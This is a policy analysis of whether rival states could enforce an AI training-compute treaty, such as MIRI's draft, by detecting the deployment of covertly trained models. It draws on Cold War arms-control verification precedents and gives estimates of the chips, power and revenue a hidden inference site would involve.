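# Detecting the deployment of covertly trained AI models as a way to enforce a compute treaty

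## What a training ban forbids and why deployment matters to it

A compute treaty is an agreement between states to limit how much computation anyone may use to build an AI model. No such treaty exists, but researchers have drafted one and have spent several years working out how inspectors could check compliance, mostly to catch violators while they are building the model. A rival state might also detect a violation later, when the violator deploys the model. A secretly built model does little for its owner until then, and deployment takes computers, electricity and perhaps customers, any of which a rival might notice. The value of detecting deployment depends on what a rival can see when the violator refuses to let inspectors in, and on whether the rival sees it soon enough to matter.

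### Training, inference and the units that measure them

A current AI model consists largely of weights, which are numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most such models have hundreds of billions of weights, and the largest have trillions. Training is the computation that produces these numbers. The model attempts a task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a large training run repeats this update thousands or millions of times, on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips that work together for weeks or months.

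Training produces a file containing the finished model. Inference means running that model to produce output, which engineers also call serving when the output goes to users. Deployment means putting the model to regular use. A company that sells access to a model has deployed it, and so has an intelligence agency that runs one only for its own analysts. The agency's deployment is harder to detect because the agency has no customers who might notice something odd.

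Training and inference overlap more than these definitions suggest. In reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, the partly trained model produces answers, and software scores them and adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This kind of training involves a lot of inference, so an observer outside the building can't assume that a site does only one or the other.

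Engineers count both kinds of work in FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and the totals for large models reach 10^24 (a one followed by 24 zeros) and beyond. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. The usual reference chip is the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia and rated at about 990 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, one H100 would need 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand would need twelve days. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one such chip. Inspectors can use this unit to add up mixed hardware under a treaty, counting a newer chip that is twice as fast as two.

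### Why training compute became the thing to regulate

AI development also depends on data, algorithms and a fairly small number of skilled people, and a government could try to regulate any of these. Compute is easier to inspect than an algorithm, which can fit on a laptop. Inspectors can count specialised chips, and housing them in large numbers requires a supplier, a building and a power line. Shavit argued that because of this physical and logistical footprint, only sizable organisations undertake large training runs, and those organisations are the best equipped to comply with rules. He added that total training compute had proved to be an indicator of a model's capabilities. A limit on compute therefore works as a rough limit on capability.

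A ceiling on FLOP also applies regardless of a model's purpose, so inspectors don't have to determine what the model is for. As Shavit pointed out, training a model for public benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and look alike from outside, and they differ at most in code and data.

Under Shavit's scheme for checking such a ceiling, each chip would occasionally store a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the owner would keep records of every training run. Inspectors would check snapshots from a random sample of chips against the declared runs to find out whether a forbidden run had taken place in the past few months. Governments would track new chips through the supply chain so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. The scheme depends on the chips' owners cooperating and on knowing where the chips are. Shavit conceded that manufacturers had already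 sold hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to locate many of them. The scheme therefore could not reliably catch runs small enough to be done on chips that governments cannot locate.

He also acknowledged that once a forbidden run has finished, somebody can copy the weights without detection and run the model on consumer graphics cards, because inference needs far less communication between chips than training does. Preventing this through hardware controls would mean policing what private citizens do on their own computers, which he thought highly unacceptable on ethical grounds. He therefore proposed regulating training and treating the spread of finished models as a separate problem. Anyone who hopes to enforce a training ban by monitoring deployment has to address this objection.

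### The MIRI draft agreement

The reference case here is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published it in late 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and presented it at a conference in 2026. They want to postpone superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) for decades if necessary, because they believe that building it with present methods would probably end in human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its governing council. Each would keep independent means of checking on the other.

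The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The coalition must approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The table below also shows how long a run of each size would take on sixteen H100s and on a thousand, at half the chips' rated speed, as Scher and colleagues assumed when they priced training runs.

| Training run | Size in FLOP | Status of a new run this size | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
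|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 10^22 | Free below, monitored above | 15 days | 6 hours |
| Upper threshold | 10^24 | Monitored below, illegal above | 4 years | 23 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | Illegal | 16 years | 3 months |
| gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10^24 | Illegal | 20 years | 4 months |

Scher and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, a Chinese and an American model from 2025, as examples of systems just over the threshold. They admit that the threshold is a guess. Nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model, and they chose a low threshold because one set too high could be disastrous. Better algorithms and data also yield more capability from the same number of operations each year, so a model trained at exactly 10^24 FLOP when the treaty takes effect could be much more capable than one trained at that size in 2025. The draft treaty tries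 to slow this change by restricting research into better training methods.

The last column matters most for a verifier. A thousand H100s would have cost about $31 million at the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give, which a state could easily afford, and they could reach the upper threshold in a little over three weeks. A rival would have only those three weeks to detect the banned training run while it was happening, but the resulting model might stay in use for years.

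The draft requires owners to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, and to run it only in a monitored facility, so that unmonitored chips can't be combined into a dangerous cluster. The drafters wanted a limit loose enough that ordinary people would never break it by accident. The table's sixteen-chip column may also explain the choice, since a cluster of that size needs four years to reach the upper threshold. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) defines chips as part of one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a job over any network.

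In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found for MIRI that a developer could spread frontier-scale training over clusters too small to need registration. MIRI has since added a second limit, which also requires registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the violator's cost for such a run. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to untried scales, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that the operation would stay secret anyway, because somebody would talk or an inspector would stumble on part of it. That may well be right, but the verifier would then be relying on informants and lucky inspections where the treaty was supposed to rely on the size of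 the cluster, which makes it more useful to have another chance to detect the violation when the model is deployed.

The draft treaty allows people to keep using the AI systems that exist when it takes effect, including those above the training threshold. A signatory that complies will therefore still have large data centres full of busy AI chips, and monitoring a registered site starts with finding out whether its chips are running an existing model or training a new one. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will at first need continuous physical access to the chips, and that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later do part of this monitoring.

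### The argument for watching deployment

The case for catching the violator at the deployment stage comes down to four premises:

1. A covertly trained model yields nothing until somebody runs it.
2. Running it at a scale that repays the effort takes many chips or many users.
3. Many chips or many users leave traces that a rival can see from outside.
4. The risk of getting caught outweighs what the violator stands to gain.

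If all of this is true, a government that expects its rivals to watch deployment has little reason to break the ban, even when it is confident of hiding the training. But every premise has to hold, and someone who gave each an 80% chance, independently of the others, would have 41% confidence that they are all true. The following sections test each premise, and none can be relied on as stated.

A model produces nothing until somebody runs it, but a government might still want to have one it isn't using. It could hold the model in reserve for a crisis, in which case the verifier would have no deployment to detect until the crisis began, when it would also have other problems to deal with. The engineers also keep whatever they learned from the training run, even if the model is never used.

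Shavit objects that a forbidden model could run on consumer graphics cards, which anyone can buy, leaving little to monitor. This objection concerns whether a model can run at all, not the scale at which it can run. A handful of cards might serve a handful of people, and a state that has risked a treaty breach presumably wants more than that. How much more depends on what the model is for. A commercial service needs many users, who are hard to keep quiet. A cyber unit may need only a few hundred copies of the model and no outside users. The worst case is AI research itself. Scher and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and, within months or a few years, produce something substantially superhuman. A violator with that plan needs no customers, and whether it needs a conspicuous number of chips has to be calculated.

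Large numbers of chips draw power, give off heat and occupy buildings. Users send requests over networks and can pass on the answers they get. A rival state can look for all of this with its national technical means, the arms-control term for satellites, signals interception and other ways of watching a country without its permission. But lawful inference leaves the same traces, and the MIRI draft lets existing models run, so a hot, busy data centre is not evidence of a violation. The verifier has to find an undeclared data centre or show that a declared one is running a prohibited model, and the second task may be impossible without getting inside.

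Whether the threat of detection deters cheating depends on who the violator is. Shavit designed his scheme against what he called a covert adversary, a party that wants to cheat but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Such a party is fairly easy to deter, but a government that weighs the odds is harder. Suppose it gains G if it gets away with the violation, loses L if a rival catches it in time, and expects to be caught with probability p. Cheating is worthwhile as long as (1 − p)G is greater than pL, so deterrence needs p to be above G/(G + L). A 10% chance of detection is enough if the loss is ten times the gain, but even a 90% chance falls just short if the gain is ten times the loss.

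Beliefs about superintelligence change these numbers greatly in both directions. A government that shares MIRI's fears sees no gain in being first, while one that thinks it could control the result may see an almost unlimited gain. Detection also counts only if it comes "in time". An ordinary military or commercial advantage builds up over months of use, so catching the model early in its deployment could still take away most of the benefit. But if the danger lies in the model itself, as Scher and colleagues believe, even the first weeks of running it are what the treaty was meant to prevent.

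### What the United States and China had agreed by the end of 2026

The United States and China, which the MIRI draft would put in charge, have so far agreed to talk. After Donald Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and a communication channel for incidents. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

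An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) classed both as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other. They do not restrain either country's AI development, and they have no verification or enforcement. According to the analysis, the great powers also have little interest in new arms control of any kind. For now, then, neither government has an agreed right to check the other's models, and each has to rely mainly on national technical means.

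Little that a verifier could use emerged in November. Ahead of the next meeting between the two presidents, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could help each side judge the models that the other chooses to show it, but those would not include a covert model.

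In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and for keeping it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day in Washington, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", the strongest language either leader has used about a shared limit. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details on what the guardrails would be, when negotiations would happen, or how the two countries would apply them. The same week, Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" that would "control or stifle" the technology (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

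Bessent also said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* said that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December and that the dispute over AI chips and export controls was still open.

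## Writing a rule whose breach can be seen from outside

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem half a century ago, when they wanted to limit each other's nuclear weapons but had to check those limits without sending inspectors. According to the State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, intensive research went into ways of verifying an agreement without access to the other side's territory. The two countries used satellites, so the negotiators had to choose limits that satellites could check. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two such agreements in May 1972.

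### What the 1972 agreements counted

One of them, the *Interim Agreement* on strategic offensive arms (1972), froze the number of fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles, which were mostly silos (concrete shafts in the ground). Neither side could start building more after 1 July 1972. The United States could have up to 710 launchers on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62.

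The agreement did not limit warheads or missiles in storage, and it let both sides modernise and replace what they had. Either side could put a better missile into an existing silo as long as the silo's dimensions did not grow by more than 10 to 15%. A satellite camera can measure the size of a silo but not the accuracy of the missile inside it.

Mobile launchers are much harder to count, and the agreement has no rule on them. The American delegation had wanted to ban land-based mobile launchers but dropped the demand to get the deal signed. It put on record that it would regard their deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The two sides also failed to agree on what a "heavy" missile was.

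The other agreement, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, prohibited nationwide defences against missiles. Each country could defend two areas, which a protocol cut to one in 1974. Each area could hold at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles at launch sites. Around the capital, the radars for these defences had to fit inside six circles, each no more than three kilometres across. Test ranges were exempt, with up to 15 launchers allowed, and modernisation was again permitted. The treaty also restricted research in one respect, by prohibiting the development and testing of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. Satellites could help check this ban only once hardware was outdoors.

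The ABM Treaty's rule on early-warning radars is the most useful precedent for AI. A large radar that warns of an attack might also help to guide interceptors, so its purpose is open to argument. The negotiators avoided that argument by requiring new warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, which a rival could check from a photograph.

### Promises not to hide

Both agreements contain nearly the same verification clause. Each side would use its own national technical means, would not interfere with the other's, and would not use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded them. As an exception, neither side had to change its current practices in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul, so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could presumably keep it. The Americans were uneasy enough to record the importance they attached to the clause for submarines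 that were fitting out or at berth. Doubtful cases went to a joint commission, where either side could raise a concern and volunteer information.

Scher and colleagues borrowed the clauses on interference and concealment for the MIRI draft but left out the exception. That could cause trouble, because ordinary computing practice conceals a great deal. Data centre roofs hide the equipment inside, and operators encrypt traffic to protect it from thieves.

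The draft also counts cyber operations among national technical means, along with satellites and signals interception. Unlike a satellite passing overhead, a cyber operation has to get past security that the owner has good reasons to maintain. Taken literally, a promise not to interfere with a rival's hacking would leave the owner's systems open to other attackers as well. A real treaty would need an exception for normal security, and that exception would protect the encryption and access controls that keep a rival from learning which model is running.

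It is also unclear how well such promises work among many countries. At a research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed an arms control database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The database covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. All 10 non-interference clauses and all 7 bans on concealment are in bilateral treaties. Their paper, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, concludes that an AI treaty with many members that protects national technical means would be novel.

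The count is correct for the database, but the conclusion may be too strong. Scher and colleagues point to similar language in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is multilateral. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe also had many members, and the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* describes on-site inspections working alongside national technical means. That treaty also covered things that can be counted, namely tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and helicopters, according to the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*.

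Still, the pattern is easy to explain. Two countries with satellites both gain by promising not to hide from each other. A country without satellites gives up concealment, gets nothing similar in return, and has to trust someone else's account of what the images show. Multilateral treaties rely more on inspectors from an international organisation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found such inspectors in 47% of multilateral cases and 5% of bilateral ones, and these organisations used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

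The MIRI draft treaty requires its technical body to give the United States and China everything it collects, to support their own verification efforts. No other member has that guarantee. If a smaller state were accused based on American satellite pictures, it and its neighbours would have reason to distrust the pictures. States outside the treaty have made no promise about concealment.

### What the MIRI draft provides on inference

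Article I of the draft forbids members to deploy superintelligence, defined as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A covertly trained model might fall well short of that definition. The numerical limits apply to training. A government that discovers an oversized training run must report it and stop it if it is still going, but the draft has no instructions for the finished weights, and no article expressly forbids running them.

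The treaty's council might be able to act against such a model under the general duty to avoid activities that "materially advance toward ASI". But it would first have to win the argument that this duty applies, and the accused government could reply that the offence ended when the training did. The draft is clearer about members that withdraw, which must cooperate in ensuring that they can't deploy systems above the treaty's thresholds.

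Scher and colleagues focused on training because they expected controls on inference to be more invasive. By their count, 50 to 100 models were already above the training threshold in mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these, so preventing people from using them is not feasible. The draft therefore lets existing models run, but limits further training of them to 10^23 FLOP.

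The draft requires large clusters to be kept in monitored facilities, whatever they are running. If the monitors can't be sufficiently sure that the chips aren't doing something prohibited, the owner must switch them off.

The drafters think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. They are unsure how hard it is to monitor inference, but expect it to get harder as models become more capable, perhaps until verification is impossible. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but a treaty signed later would need a new judgement about stronger models. They accept that the rules must also cover inference if somebody has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone.

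### Three possible rules on deployment

A treaty could fill this gap with a rule about where models run (the site rule), which models run (the list rule), or what the models on offer can do (the capability rule).

The site rule forbids running AI models at an undeclared site. To show a breach, a verifier would have to prove that an undeclared building contains enough AI chips to fall under the treaty and that the chips are performing inference. Requiring proof of inference makes the rule needlessly weak, because the owner could claim that the chips were idle or simulating the weather. The rule works better if having the chips there is itself the breach, as in the MIRI draft. Similarly, building a new missile silo broke the Interim Agreement's freeze whether or not a missile ever went into it.

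Even then, there may be an innocent explanation. A building that draws a lot of power and gives off heat may contain ordinary processors, be used to mine cryptocurrency or have nothing to do with computing. A company may also have moved chips without filing the paperwork. A rival can find the building from outside, but it will often need purchase records, an informant or a visit to find out what is inside.

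The MIRI draft provides for such visits, with access within 24 hours of the executive council calling for a challenge inspection. But the council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that challenge inspections have tended to go unused when a great power backed the violator. They propose that anomalies in computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation.

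The site rule also doesn't cover a violator who runs the banned model in a declared data centre. The list rule does, because it bans running an unlisted model at any site. This rule comes closest to banning the actual offence, but it is the hardest to check from outside. A rival has to prove which model is running on the chips, and heat and electricity use don't reveal that. If the model is available to the public, the rival can at least query it. Otherwise the rival needs a defector, a spy or a successful cyber operation.

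Even a rival who obtained the weights might not be able to prove a breach. Because the MIRI draft leaves small training runs unreported, many lawful models would not be on any list. The list would therefore need a minimum model size. Owners may also retrain listed models within the limits, and each retraining produces different weights. A file that matches nothing on the list could be a banned model or a recent lawful update of a listed one. Determining which it is would require inspectors with access to the owner's records and machines.

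The capability rule would forbid anyone from offering a model that performs above a stated level. A rival could gather evidence of a breach by opening an account and testing the model. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability, but settled for counting FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. A rule that applies at deployment avoids this problem because the model already exists and can be tested.

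A high score can still have an innocent explanation. The model may have seen the test questions during training, in which case the score overstates its ability. Or the capability may be real and the training lawful. For example, the notes to the MIRI draft mention the possibility that somebody could find a way of prompting an old model that makes it perform much better. The model's owner would then be in breach of the capability rule although nobody had broken the training ban. The treaty would have to either punish owners of lawfully trained models or treat a high score as a reason to investigate.

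Both sides would also have to trust the test. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that no comparable method can yet detect potential harm from an AI system in advance. The tests would quickly become outdated, too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the 1997 inspection procedures for chemical weapons largely still work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

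The words "on offer" are a bigger weakness, because they exclude any model that an intelligence agency or an AI laboratory keeps for its own use. Negotiators could extend the rule to any model in use, but an outsider would have no way to test the models that matter most.

Of the three rules, only the site rule gives a rival something to look for when the violator has no customers. Its main use may be to narrow the violator's options. A government with a banned model would have to run it in a hidden data centre, where satellites might find the building, or in a declared one, where inspectors might identify the model. The second risk exists only if the treaty also has a list rule and the inspectors have a working technical check.

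### How far the comparison with missiles goes

A missile silo is built to launch missiles, so finding a new one is strong, though not always conclusive, evidence that a country has broken a limit on launchers. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, discusses the alleged Soviet construction of "special-purpose silos" that were launch control facilities. A silo containing a control room is not a launcher, but a photograph from above may not show the difference.

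This ambiguity is normal with AI chips. The same chip can run a listed model in the morning and a banned one in the afternoon. If the two models have the same size and design, the chip performs much the same arithmetic on different numbers.

The nearest precedent for telling lookalikes apart is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, according to Fujimoto and Benz. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, which worked because the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors could weigh large vehicles and x-ray some of them,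 though Scher and colleagues note that they could not enter the factories.

So a treaty can ban one object and permit a similar one, but under the INF Treaty this required a physical difference that inspectors could measure and permission for them to stand at the gate with instruments. A rival that relies on national technical means has no such permission. Even if it did, Scher and colleagues expect that power draw, heat and network traffic measured at the fence of a data centre would give only some clues about the work inside.

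The 1972 agreements could also tolerate some undetected violations. American missile submarines of the time carried 16 launchers each. If the Soviet Union had hidden one submarine of that size, it would have exceeded its ceiling of 950 launchers by less than 2%, which would hardly have changed the balance between the two countries. Scher and colleagues believe that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, so in their view a single hidden site could defeat the treaty. How hard that site would be to find depends first on how many chips it needs.

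## Calculating how much inference a violator needs

The computing power needed to run a model depends mainly on the model's size and how much text it processes, so a verifier can estimate how large a hidden site would be before looking for one. But the verifier will rarely know the size of the banned model or how efficiently its owner runs the chips. The estimate also varies greatly with what the model is used for.

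### The two formulas

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word. For each token, a chip multiplies every weight by some number and adds the result to a running total. That is two FLOP per weight, so a model with N weights needs about 2N FLOP to process one token.

Training repeats this calculation and then works backwards through the model to find out how much each weight contributed to the error. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, the backward step generally costs twice as much as the forward one, which makes a token three times as expensive in training as in inference. For a model and a training text of D tokens, this gives:

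- training: about 6 × N × D FLOP in total
- inference: about 2 × N FLOP for every token processed

The tokens processed include those the model reads and those it writes, although a server can store its work on earlier text instead of repeating it. Both formulas leave out the computation needed to relate each token to the text before it, which is small for short texts and grows with length.

They also assume a dense model, which uses every weight to process every token. Many large models are instead mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. For these, N is the number of weights used per token, but the chips' memory still has to hold every weight.

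A common rule of thumb for using training compute efficiently is 20 tokens per weight, so a dense model with 160 billion weights would train on 3.2 trillion tokens. That training takes about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the upper threshold in the MIRI draft. The finished model uses 320 billion FLOP to process each token, so its owner would have to run 9.6 trillion tokens through it before inference had used as much compute as training.

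Under the same rule of thumb, a developer who doubles the number of weights, N, also doubles the number of training tokens. Training compute therefore grows with the square of N, while the compute needed to generate a token grows only in proportion to N. Epoch AI found this relation in published language models in 2023, when a single inference usually took about the square root of the training compute. A training run that exceeds the threshold a hundredfold thus produces a model that needs only about ten times as much compute to run as one trained at the threshold, so a larger violation is not proportionally easier to detect during deployment.

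### Why lifetime inference stays close to training compute

The formulas don't limit how long an owner can run a model, but in practice training and inference tend to use similar amounts of compute. Epoch AI proposed a reason for this in 2024, shortly after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Developers at the time were training models on about 10 trillion tokens, and each training token takes as much compute as three inference tokens. A year of OpenAI's inference therefore used about as much compute as training one large model.

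According to Epoch AI, this is because developers can trade training compute for inference compute and vice versa. They can train a small model on far more text than the rule of thumb recommends, so that it performs like a larger one but takes less compute to run. They can also use less compute in training and have the model reason at length, or generate many answers and keep the best.

Suppose a laboratory uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training would let it serve equally good answers with a tenth of the inference compute, it could use 10 units for each and cut its total from 101 to 20. More generally, suppose 1% more training compute saves r% of inference compute. Extra training then reduces total compute until training compute equals r times inference compute, when another 1% of training adds as much compute as it saves. At that point, training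 and inference compute differ by more than a factor of ten only if r is above 10 or below 0.1. Judging by the largest savings that Epoch AI lists for each technique, r lies between about 0.6 and 2.

The argument fails if a laboratory has already used up the available trade-offs, in which case inference could take most of the compute. It also assumes that the laboratory can foresee demand. The laboratory sets the training budget before anyone has used the model, so unexpectedly low or high demand can push the ratio far from the predicted value.

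Company accounts fit the prediction fairly well. In 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D, which includes training.

OpenAI's own accounts for 2025 look more lopsided. They list $19.18 billion for research and development and $7.5 billion as cost of revenue, which probably reflects inference, according to Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. But the research budget also covers staff, and the $10.59 billion of it that went to Microsoft is probably closer to what OpenAI spent on computing. OpenAI expects the balance between training and inference to stay within the same range. Of the $665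 billion it plans to spend on both through 2030, nearly $440 billion is for training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

Anthropic has shifted its compute spending towards research. Serving customers took at most 27% of that spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company told investors that demand exceeded its compute, so customers' share might have been higher if it had had more chips.

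These figures compare inference with all of a laboratory's model development, including experiments. A treaty violator has one large training run to hide, so the better comparison is with the final run that produces a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of that spending for OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. OpenAI thus spent about $500 million on the final runs of its released models and 3.6 times as much on inference. If Anthropic's share was in the same range, it spent between $570 million and $1.3 billion on final runs in the first half of 2026. It spent up to $3 billion serving paying and free users, or two to five times as much.

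So the factor of ten holds for both companies, at least in dollars, but it may not hold for a violator. Epoch AI's laboratory wants to minimise its compute bill, whereas a violator also wants to minimise its chance of getting caught. The same trade-off lets a violator shift work from a stage that rivals watch closely to one they don't. A treaty that made deployment very risky would encourage violators to train for longer and run smaller models.

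### Selling access from 500 chips

Suppose the owner of the 160-billion-weight model runs it on 500 H100s and sells access. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues gave, the chips would cost about $15 million. Assume a total budget of $30 million, which leaves about $15 million for the building, the power supply and the premium on goods bought in secret.

For inference, engineers often use 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the 16-bit arithmetic common in training but twice as fast on an H100. The chip is rated at about 1,980 trillion 8-bit FLOP per second. It achieves only a fraction of this when serving a model, because the model generates one token at a time and the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Processing many requests together raises the fraction, since the chip can use each weight it fetches for all of them. The example assumes 10% utilisation,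 meaning that the chip does useful arithmetic at a tenth of its rated speed.

At that rate, the 500 chips process about 309,000 tokens per second, or 27 billion a day. At $2 per million tokens, a service running at full load would earn about $54,000 a day and recover the $30 million in about 18 months, ignoring running costs. In a year, it would use about as much compute as the training run.

The site would draw about 0.65 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip including servers, networking and cooling. That is enough for about 500 households, based on Epoch AI's comparison of OpenAI's power use with that of American homes. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 (1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100-equivalents) give 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which is slightly lower, as expected for a fleet with many newer chips. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for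 the site would cost $1,600 a day, which hardly affects the result.

The site would serve 270,000 people if each used 100,000 tokens a day. That is heavy use, about 75,000 words, or the length of a novel. People who only chat with the model would use much less, so the site would need many more of them to keep its chips busy.

The table changes one assumption at a time. Its last column gives the number of H100s needed to run 10,000 AI agents under the same assumptions, a case discussed below.

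| Assumption changed | Tokens a day from 500 chips | Income a day | Time to recover $30 million | Chips for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 billion | $54,000 | 18 months | 800 |
| Utilisation 5% | 13.5 billion | $27,000 | 3 years | 1,600 |
| Utilisation 20% | 54 billion | $108,000 | 9 months | 400 |
| 16 billion weights | 270 billion | $540,000 | 2 months | 80 |
| 1.6 trillion weights | 2.7 billion | $5,400 | 15 years | 8,100 |
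| $1.40 per million tokens | 27 billion | $38,000 | 26 months | 800 |
| $8.30 per million tokens | 27 billion | $224,000 | 4 months | 800 |
| OpenAI's output per chip, early 2024 | 1.6 billion | $3,200 | 25 years | 13,000 |

Customers pay less for a small model than for a large one, so the rows for model size exaggerate the effect on income, but they don't exaggerate the effect on the number of chips. A dense model with 1.6 trillion weights would also need at least 20 H100s just to hold it in memory, which is more than the MIRI draft lets anyone keep unregistered. The 160-billion-weight model fits in the memory of two H100s, with a third for working space.

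Utilisation is harder to estimate. Denain and Wu used assumed rather than measured figures for reinforcement learning, which is largely inference: 5 to 20% in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix.

Altman's figure of 100 billion tokens a day allows a rough check of the example against a real service. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. If three in ten of them were serving users, in line with the 2024 spending, each produced about 3.2 million tokens a day, whereas the example assumes 53 million. Larger models, chips idle at night and input tokens that Altman didn't count probably explain part of the gap. Serving software has also improved since. Still, a verifier who relied on the 10% figure could easily underestimate the number of chips several-fold.

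The two prices in the table come from Anthropic's accounts and the cost of renting an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 an index of transactions put the rental price at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Anthropic took in $1.14 for every dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2025, and $6.84 a year later. If the violator took in as much per dollar spent on 500 chips at the transaction price, it would charge about $1.40 or $8.30 per million tokens. The higher figure is what a leading company can charge when demand exceeds its supply, and an anonymous seller with an illegal product would presumably have to accept less.

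An owner who lawfully rented out 500 H100s at a declared site would receive about $33,000 a day. Selling the banned model at $2 per million tokens would bring in only $21,000 a day more, which is what the violation itself is worth. No state would break a treaty for that amount, but a company might if it expected to charge Anthropic's 2026 prices or to grow far beyond 500 chips. Such growth would make it far more conspicuous.

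### Keeping the model for internal use

An owner with no customers can use the whole capacity for its own work. The most likely workload is agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by planning steps, running programs and reading the results. Suppose a laboratory or an intelligence agency runs 10,000 agents at once, each writing 50 tokens per second, several times faster than a person reads. With the same model and utilisation, this takes 1 megawatt of power and about 800 H100s, each shared by about twelve agents.

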